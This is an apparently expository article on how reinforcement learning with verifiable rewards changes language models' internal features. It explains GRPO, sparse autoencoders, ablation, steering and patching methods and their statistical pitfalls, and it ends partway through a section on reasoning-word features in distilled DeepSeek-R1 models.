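# Causal role of internal features in language model reasoning after reinforcement learning

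## Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and the features inside a model

Language models solve hard mathematics problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to do this well. The model samples its own solutions to a problem and receives a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts the final answer. The method works only where a machine can check answers, so most research on it concerns mathematics and programming. RLVR has a large effect on test scores, but how it changes the network's internal activity is much less clear. Since 2025 researchers have tried to find out by splitting that activity into components called features, looking for those that the training strengthens, and changing them by hand to see whether the model's reasoning changes.

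### From sampled answers to changed weights

Training starts from a base model, which here means the model as it was before the reasoning training under study. For each problem, the model generates several complete solutions, called rollouts, often eight. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. One may set up the right equation but make an arithmetic error, while another may reach the correct answer. The checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The intermediate steps are not graded. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words and word pieces) in the better rollouts more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. The updated model generates new rollouts for the next problems.

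Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the score of rollout i, known as its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the log-probability of a rollout's tokens in proportion to its advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are wrong. A single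 correct rollout among eight gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward then gives no direction in which to move the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) calls these problems "zero-variance samples" and points out that the only thing that still changes the weights is the penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, if training includes one. GRPO therefore learns from problems that the current model solves some of the time, which is one reason the difficulty of the training problems matters.

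Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out what this implies for any pattern that turns up in some rollouts, say a habit of rechecking a sum. Let n of the G rollouts succeed, and let the pattern occur in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts that contain it gives a quantity proportional to

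$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

so the pattern spreads if it is more common among successes than among failures on the same problem. The derivation leaves out clipping (a limit on the size of each step) and the drift penalty, and its authors offer it only as an argument about direction. Still, it gives a concrete reason for caution about everything that follows. A pattern can grow because it helps, or because it happens to accompany something that helps, and the algorithm has no means of telling the two apart except by seeing more rollouts. Imitation is cruder still. A model that learns to copy successful solutions also copies whatever useless steps they contain, because it never sees the failures.

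### The residual stream, and how to read it

The models in question are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds its output back:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{output}_\ell$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vector has 1,536 entries. Layers pass information to later layers through this vector, so it is a natural place to observe the model's computation and intervene on it.

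Researchers do not usually try to interpret the entries one by one. They look for directions in the space of activations, and a feature in the sense used here is such a direction, found by a decomposition method, whose strength one can read at each token. The most common method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

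$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here h is the activation, with d entries, and z holds the strengths of m features, where m is typically much larger than d. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for instance by cutting off negative values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, the vectors b are constant offsets, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of active features small, either by penalizing their strengths or by keeping only the K largest.

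Take a made-up activation with four entries, h = (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4), and a dictionary of eight features with no offset. Suppose the encoder returns zero for five of them and 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for the rest. The decoder then computes

$$2.0\,(1,0,0,0) + 1.0\,(0,0.6,0.8,0) + 0.5\,(0,0,0.6,0.8) = (2.0,\,0.6,\,1.1,\,0.4)$$

and the reconstruction is exact, which in practice it never quite is. A researcher would next collect the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. Perhaps one fires on digits, another on the result of a calculation, and the weakest just before the model goes back to check its work. The labels come from this reading, done by people or by another language model. The autoencoder supplies only the directions.

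The method has two weaknesses. First, the training objective rewards faithful reconstruction, so it favours directions along which activations vary a lot. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these directions do not necessarily affect what the model does. Second, the dictionary depends partly on its random initialisation. The same paper cites a finding that when researchers retrain a large SAE on the same data with a different initialisation, only about 30% of the features match. Small dictionaries are considerably more stable.

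Two separately trained autoencoders have unrelated dictionaries, so feature 2,026 in one does not correspond to feature 2,026 in the other. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a crosscoder, which solves this by learning one shared dictionary from the activations of two or more models at once. Researchers can then compare the models feature by feature.

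### Which models count as trained by reinforcement learning

People use the term "reasoning model" loosely, which has caused some confusion about what the experiments show. Venhoff and colleagues compare nine reasoning models and group them by how they were trained.

The Open-Reasoner-Zero models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. The "zero" means that no imitation stage came first. DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on worked solutions from its large reasoning model R1, which had been rewarded for right answers. The distilled models received no such rewards, only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given texts. Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with SFT on reasoning demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

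Several well-known results about features in "RL reasoning" come from distilled models. They may well be correct about those models, but a feature that appears in R1-Distill and not in its base model could have come from distillation. Showing that reinforcement learning would also produce it would require a further experiment. The "base" model in a comparison may also be distilled already. DeepCoder-14B, a programming model, was trained by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model, so its starting point already contained whatever distillation had added.

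### New machinery, or more use of the old

The experiments on features bear on a dispute about whether RLVR builds reasoning procedures that the base model lacked or makes the model more likely to use procedures it already had. The dispute in its present form dates to April 2025, when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, giving each model many attempts at a problem.

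They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% success rate gives about a 92% chance in 256 tries. The trained models scored much higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The team read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard grade-school problems that it had answered correctly and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. They also argued that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions, although that comparison used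 only two problems. By contrast, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed clearly above its base model at every k they plotted.

Later work has also found the drop at large k. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. The meaning of the drop is less settled, since a net loss can include real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a problem the model solves once in eight tries already has a pass@256 of practically 1, so more training on it cannot raise that figure but can narrow the range of solutions the model produces. In the paper's runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised pass@1 on the MATH-500 benchmark from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%, although some problems that the base model had failed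 in all 256 attempts became solvable.

Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such problems because it scores each answer relative to its group, and every answer in the group is equally wrong. The experiment instead scored each wrong answer −1, which pushes the model away from its failed attempts. The evidence comes from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

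Nobody knows exactly what ordinary models' pretraining data contained, so it is hard to say whether a skill is new. Several groups have therefore built settings where they can tell. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual string transformations and found that reinforcement learning then taught it to chain them in combinations it had not seen, while next-token prediction on the same data did not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO on problems in that range improved pass@1 but did not change pass@128, as the amplification view predicts. GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could do reliably, raised pass@128 on the harder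 problems by up to 42%.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new procedures comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who pretrained a small transformer on single steps of a symbol-rewriting game. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 tries per problem, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved such problems within 16. The trained model had learned to merge several steps into one valid step. They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After training with GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four rising levels of difficulty within 16 tries, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. These problems were hard because the step-by-step solution did not fit into the permitted length. The models learned to compress their reasoning, but this depended on their pretraining.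 When pretraining had shown the rewriting steps mostly in isolation and seldom in sequences, the shortcuts never reliably appeared.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first imitated some two-part examples. Without those examples it made no progress, even though it could solve each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's result. The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that SFT followed by reinforcement learning improved pass@1 without widening coverage, which is the familiar pattern, whereas reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

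Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination, provided that sampling produces a success. If the component skills are missing, reinforcement learning on final answers has little to reinforce. Experiments with three small models support the second claim, since some that performed every component reliably still failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution. One would expect this from the GRPO formula. Qu's position seems to me the best reading of the evidence so far, though it relies heavily on synthetic tasks.

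Almost all of this evidence concerns what models write. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activations of the open model OLMo-2-1B at 13 points during its training. At each point they fitted probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect reasoning mistakes planted in the text. The probes' accuracy stayed flat, between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance on the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the training doesn't change the model's thinking. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% in this run, and such a small improvement may leave little to detect. A probe also shows what information an activation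 contains, which may not be the information the model uses.

Features offer a more direct test. If RLVR mostly amplifies what the base model can already do, the features the trained model relies on should already exist in the base model, and strengthening them there should produce some of the same reasoning. If RLVR builds new mechanisms, some of those features should have no counterpart in the base model. The two cases are harder to distinguish when features are combined, because a model could learn a new procedure by using old features in a new order, and a dictionary that describes one token at a time would reveal no new features.

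## How to test whether a model uses a feature

A paper on reasoning features may report that training strengthened a feature, that the feature fires when the model reasons, that adding it changes the output, and that the model relies on it. These are four different claims, but papers often treat them as one. The first three can all be true even if the feature plays no part in how the model ordinarily solves problems.

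To show that training strengthened a feature, researchers compare its activity before and after training, using the same feature dictionary for both models. Both models have to read the same text, because a trained model may write longer solutions with more checking. A feature for checking would then fire more often on that model's own output, even if the feature's response to any given text had not changed. The comparison should also cover more than one training run, since any single run will strengthen some features by chance. Even if a feature does get stronger, this is weak evidence that the model uses it, because GRPO strengthens whatever accompanies success.

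If a feature fires more on reasoning than on other text, in passages that weren't used to find it, this shows that it can be read off during reasoning, but not that the model uses it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) searched four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then measured which of them affected the model's verdict on simple factual statements. One or two neurons per model accounted for more than half of the effect. Some of the other directions did nothing and some pushed against the correct verdict, although their labels looked just as relevant.

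To show that pushing activations along a feature's direction changes the output, researchers must compare the effect with that of same-sized pushes in other directions. A larger effect shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model ever produces such a push itself. To show that the model relies on the feature, researchers must remove it, or replace its value with one from another ordinary input, and find that this harms the behaviour more than interfering with comparable features does. Reliance matters most for understanding RLVR and is the hardest to establish.

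### Ablating, clamping and steering

An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum of features, so changing one feature's strength from z_j to a new value v moves the activation along that feature's direction d_j (its column of W_dec) and nowhere else:

$$h' = h + (v - z_j)\,d_j$$

Editing the activation h directly keeps the part of it that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Some experiments instead replace h with the edited reconstruction. Their baseline should be the model running on the unedited reconstruction, because reconstruction errors alone can lower accuracy.

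Most interventions differ only in the choice of v. The table applies them to the made-up activation from the previous section, (2.0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.4), whose weakest feature has strength 0.5 and direction (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). The other values are invented too.

| Intervention | New strength v | Resulting activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | (2.0, 0.6, 0.80, 0.00) | Does behaviour suffer without the feature? |
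| Mean ablation | 0.1, its average | (2.0, 0.6, 0.86, 0.08) | Does behaviour suffer when the feature stops varying? |
| Clamping | 5, at every token | (2.0, 0.6, 3.80, 4.00) | What does the model do when the feature is very strong? |
| Steering | 0.5 + 2 | (2.0, 0.6, 2.30, 2.00) | Does a push in this direction change the output? |
| Activation patching | 0.9, from another prompt | (2.0, 0.6, 1.34, 0.72) | Does the difference between the prompts pass through the feature? |

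*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. SAE features are an exception, since a strength of zero means that the feature is absent, as it is on most tokens. The two ablations barely differ for a feature that fires rarely, because its mean is close to zero. If a feature fires on nearly every token, zero is an unusual value and the mean is safer.

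Clamping holds a feature at one value everywhere, including places where it would normally be silent. Steering adds a fixed amount whatever the current strength, so h′ = h + α d_j. The size of α needs attention. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied a distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 model and scaled each push to the length of the activation itself:

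$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert d_j\rVert}\,d_j$$

At their highest setting, α = 1.5, the added vector is one and a half times as long as everything the layer originally held.

### Patching between prompts

Activation patching takes the new value from a real run of the model on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save an activation, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of its own, and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If L is the score of interest, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, the effect of patching component n is

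$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

where x is the prompt under test and x′ the one that supplies the activation. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test ignores components that merely register English or the fact that a place name comes next. An ablation would disturb those as well. The difficulty for research on reasoning is that patching works best on pairs of texts that match token for token, and long solutions rarely do.

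The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose a model rechecks its work when either of two features fires. Corrupting one of them changes nothing because the other still works, while restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the rechecking back. If rechecking needed both features, corrupting either one would stop it, and restoring only one would not bring it back.

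Ahmad and colleagues put ablation and patching on one scale. Let a feature have strength a on prompt x and a′ on its partner x′, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and difference Δ = a′ − a. Setting the strength to v then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, at λ = −1 the feature takes its strength from the partner prompt, and at λ = 0 it carries no information about the difference between the two prompts. If the feature's strength is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its partner, zero ablation corresponds to λ = −2, which is past the full swap. If the strengths are 6 and 0, it corresponds to λ = −1. Zero ablation can therefore be a much larger intervention on one prompt than on another, and an experiment that averages over prompts combines interventions of different sizes.

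### Attribution patching and path patching

Every exact measurement needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter model, far too many to patch one at a time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. For an SAE feature the estimate is

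$$I_j \approx (v - z_j)\; d_j^{\top}\,\nabla_h L$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Troitskii and colleagues used a version of it to score all 32,768 features of a crosscoder by their contribution to the probability of the word "wait".

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, and it can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient may be close to zero at the current activation even though a full-sized change would move the output a lot, or a component's direct and indirect effects may nearly cancel in the estimate. They recommend ranking the candidates by attribution and then running actual patching on the top ones. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. Measuring a small sample exactly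 and shifting the remaining estimates by the typical error reduced the total error by up to 26% without extra computation.

Path patching tests which route an effect takes through the model. A feature might trigger backtracking directly or through a later attention head (a unit that copies information between tokens). Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases because it changes everything downstream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a procedure that can. Researchers patch the sending component, freeze the attention heads between it and the receiving component at their original values, and record what the receiver would then compute. They then run the model again with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Any change in the output must have travelled from the sender to the receiver without passing through another head.

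### How an intervention can mislead

In the table, clamping increased the activation's length from 2.4 to 5.9. Later layers may never have received such an input during training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions routinely push activations outside their natural range, and mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Sometimes this is harmless, because the unnatural part doesn't affect what later layers compute. In other cases it triggers computation that the model never performs on ordinary inputs, and the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

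Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easy it is to notice when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model does not normally use. In four pretrained models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed activity out of its normal range. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones was a poor guide to this dependence. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that worked without one. Interventions optimised to succeed were especially likely to rely on planted pathways, which is a reason for caution about any trained steering vector.

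How often this happens in ordinary models is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine signal. Their check also works badly when each neuron stays in range and only the combination of activations is unnatural.

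Steering along the same direction can also have different effects at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A label based on passages where a feature fires at normal strength may therefore not describe what the feature does when clamped to ten times that strength.

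General damage is probably a more common problem. To solve a mathematics problem, a model must often write hundreds of tokens without a fatal mistake, so almost any disturbance lowers accuracy. Damage can even look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a model favours the wrong answer, a patch that makes it less sure of everything will narrow the gap between the wrong and right answers' scores. They advise looking at each answer's score separately.

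Backup pathways cause the opposite error, making ablation understate a component's effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70%, so ablation shows only about 30% of the layer's real effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation across model families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

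Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that parts of the model already oppose the signal and have less to oppose after an ablation, so nothing new switches on. Of the 81 downstream directions they could test, 68 responded in proportion to how much of the signal the ablation removed, and 52 of those already opposed the signal in the intact model. Under either explanation, a model may use a feature even if removing it doesn't hurt performance, and ablating several related features together is a better test than ablating each alone.

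Picking the feature with the largest measured effect can make a feature that does nothing look important. Suppose a team ablates 1,000 features that have no effect, and the measurement error for each is about 4 points of accuracy. The largest apparent effect will be around 13 points. If the team reports that feature's score on the same problems it used to choose it, the result will look excellent but will vanish on new problems.

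Finally, steering may do no more than make the model emit a word. Among the features that raised the probability of "wait", Troitskii and colleagues found many that quickly led to strings like "WaitWait..." when they steered upwards. Their guess is that these features contribute the word itself, and it is unclear whether they trigger any reasoning. The team also steered four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Three left accuracy near the baseline of 81%, at 79%, 81% and 84%, which is within sampling error. The fourth was one of the features that promote "wait", and it lengthened the solutions by 45% and lowered accuracy to 61%. The model's text changed a great deal, but the extra text did not help. (Inserting the words without touching any feature is a more direct check, and a later section describes one.)

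### Controls, and a worked example

The most useful control is to repeat the intervention with random features. These should match the chosen features in how often they fire and how much they change the activation, because silencing a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand will affect the output less than silencing one that fires on every line. Random features are also a stricter comparison than random directions, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction probably has little effect on later layers.

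In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) show how much such a control can change a result. They trained a small network to choose which SAE feature to amplify at each token in Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, the score rose from 41.46 to 49.12. Amplifying a random feature raised it to 45.35, so about half of the gain did not depend on the choice of feature. Amplifying the most active feature gave 48.03. The unsteered score also varied across three seeds with a standard deviation of 9 points, more than the whole gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the steered model scored 55.55% against 51.5% without steering, but restricting the unsteered model to the four answer letters gave 55.19%, so nearly all of that improvement came from answer format.

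Researchers should also fix the list of features and the strength of the intervention before they look at the test problems. Ahmad and colleagues did this well by choosing their candidates from the weights alone, fitting the response at three doses, predicting two doses they had not yet run, and correcting for the number of directions tested. Testing the intervention on an unrelated task, such as recalling facts, shows whether it damages the model in general. Researchers need several seeds for the reinforcement learning run, the autoencoder and the sampling of solutions, because chance affects each of them.

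In a hypothetical example, a model trained by RLVR solves 60% of 500 held-out problems. A team picks ten features that fire when the model checks its work, and setting them to zero lowers accuracy to 48%. The sampling error on that 12-point drop is about 2 points, so the drop is real. The team then does the same to 20 matched sets of ten random features, and accuracy falls by 10 points on average.

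The effect specific to the checking features is therefore

$$12 - 10 = 2 \text{ points}$$

and even that may be noise. If five of the 20 random sets cost 12 points or more, the usual estimate of the chance that a random set does at least as much damage is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 29%. If all 20 sets cost between 9 and 11 points, the checking features probably do matter slightly more than others, but five sixths of the headline figure is still general damage. The same 12 points would be impressive if random sets cost 1 point and the model's recall of facts stayed intact. A paper that reported only the fall from 60% to 48% would read identically in all three cases. Nor would the poor result prove that the model ignores the features, since a backup pathway could be hiding their role.

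### Whether SAE features are the right unit

All of these tests assume that the researcher has chosen sensible things to intervene on. The 30% match rate for retrained autoencoders, mentioned earlier, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The match rate was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and 42% for one of about 32,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M, where even after training nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in no other. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a feature with a convincing label may still not appear in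 another autoencoder.

The problem may be milder in practice than one would expect from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them cover the same small region of activation space across autoencoders, but each one divides the region differently. Researchers who rely on a single numbered feature should therefore check that a second autoencoder finds it too, or intervene on the whole group.

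Several groups argued in 2026 for returning to neurons, the individual units inside a layer's feed-forward block (its MLP). Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, so the formulas for ablation and steering apply unchanged. Neurons also need no separate training, so there is no learned dictionary that could differ between training runs. The usual objection is that a single neuron fires on many unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

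*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer, which seems incoherent until you see that it promotes the word "John" in both cases. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. If habits such as backtracking are also spread across many neurons, ablating one will reveal little.

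Sparsity is also a matter of degree. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-layer neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

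Neurons are useful for studying what training changes because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as its base model, so researchers can compare the two directly without a crosscoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap did this for models with hidden behaviours and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. That resembles the amplification view of RLVR, but their cases did not include reasoning training. SAE features are more convenient when a behaviour draws on many neurons, and most of the experiments in the following sections use them or other directions in the residual stream. Experiments on neurons and SAE features both need matched controls, and an effect that appears with both deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single dictionary.

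## Features that fire on reasoning words in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

Reasoning models write words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" far more often than textbook solutions do. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026, first posted in March 2025) treated these words as signs that a model is reasoning. They looked for SAE features that fire around these words, and reported that amplifying those features led to longer solutions and higher benchmark scores. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

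### Choosing the words and scoring the features

The word list came from OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset that pairs problems with reference solutions and with R1's own solutions. For each word, the team subtracted its frequency in the reference solutions from its frequency in R1's. They kept the words with the largest differences, dropped those that are very common in Google Books, and picked ten of the rest by hand, guided by linguistic research on how people talk while exploring an idea. This procedure assumes that reasoning features fire near such words, so a feature that carries out a substitution in an equation, several lines away from any "wait" or "maybe", will score badly even if the solution depends on it.

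The team trained an SAE on the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the network. The SAE has 65,536 features, 16 for each of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. The team trained it on one billion tokens, half from ordinary chatbot conversations and half from R1's solutions. About 85 features are active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounts for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

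ReasonScore then ranks the features. For feature i it is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here μᵢᴿ is the feature's average activation near reasoning words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it. The average marked ¬R covers all other tokens. Dividing each average by its sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total activation. Without the factor H, the score would be positive for any feature with a larger share near reasoning words than elsewhere.

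H is the entropy factor, which measures how evenly the feature's activity spreads over the ten words:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r)$$

where pᵢ(r) is the fraction belonging to word r, computed from the feature's average strength around each word. H is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. The exponent α, which the team set to 0.7, controls the size of the penalty.

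Suppose two made-up features both have an average strength of 0.8 near reasoning words and 0.2 elsewhere, and the averages of all features add up to 200 in both places. Feature A responds equally to five of the ten words, while Feature B has 95% of its activity around "wait" and 5% around "maybe".

| Feature | Share near reasoning words | H | H^0.7 | Share elsewhere | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
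| A | 0.0040 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| B | 0.0040 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.0010 | −0.0003 |

B's score falls below zero although it is just as selective overall. The entropy factor therefore screens out detectors for a single word, but a detector for five words passes easily. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, later tested this same SAE and argue that candidate reasoning features mostly follow wording, as the next section explains. (Another group tracked ReasonScore during reinforcement learning, which comes up in the section on problem difficulty.)

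Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens and kept the top 0.3%, or 200 features. They then read the passages on which each one fired, and kept the 46 that fired reliably on one recognisable concept, did so in varied reasoning tasks, and promoted output words that made sense for reasoning. They sorted the behaviour they saw into uncertainty (feature 61104, for example), exploration of alternatives (25953) and reflection on earlier steps (4395 and 46691). As a further check, they steered each feature up and down and asked GPT-4o to describe how the text changed. Five of the 46 fell into a mixed "other behavior" group.

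ReasonScore measures only where a feature fires. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects features by their effect on the output. The method first keeps only the features that raise the probability of words tied to a strategy such as backtracking, which removes over 99% of the dictionary. It then ranks the remaining features by how well steering with them produces the strategy. Fang, Wang and colleagues report that this can redirect models from wrong paths to right ones, with a gain of 7 points in accuracy. The first filter still depends on a list of words, but the ranking measures the effect of steering.

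### Longer solutions and higher scores

Galichin and colleagues steered a feature by adding twice its largest observed strength to the activation while the model wrote its response. This takes the feature well outside its usual range, so the results cannot show that the model normally relies on it.

The researchers first steered the model by amplifying each of the 46 features that had passed the manual check, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 left it about the same or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. The researchers then ran the full test on the nine best features and on feature 3942, which they included because it made solutions much shorter.

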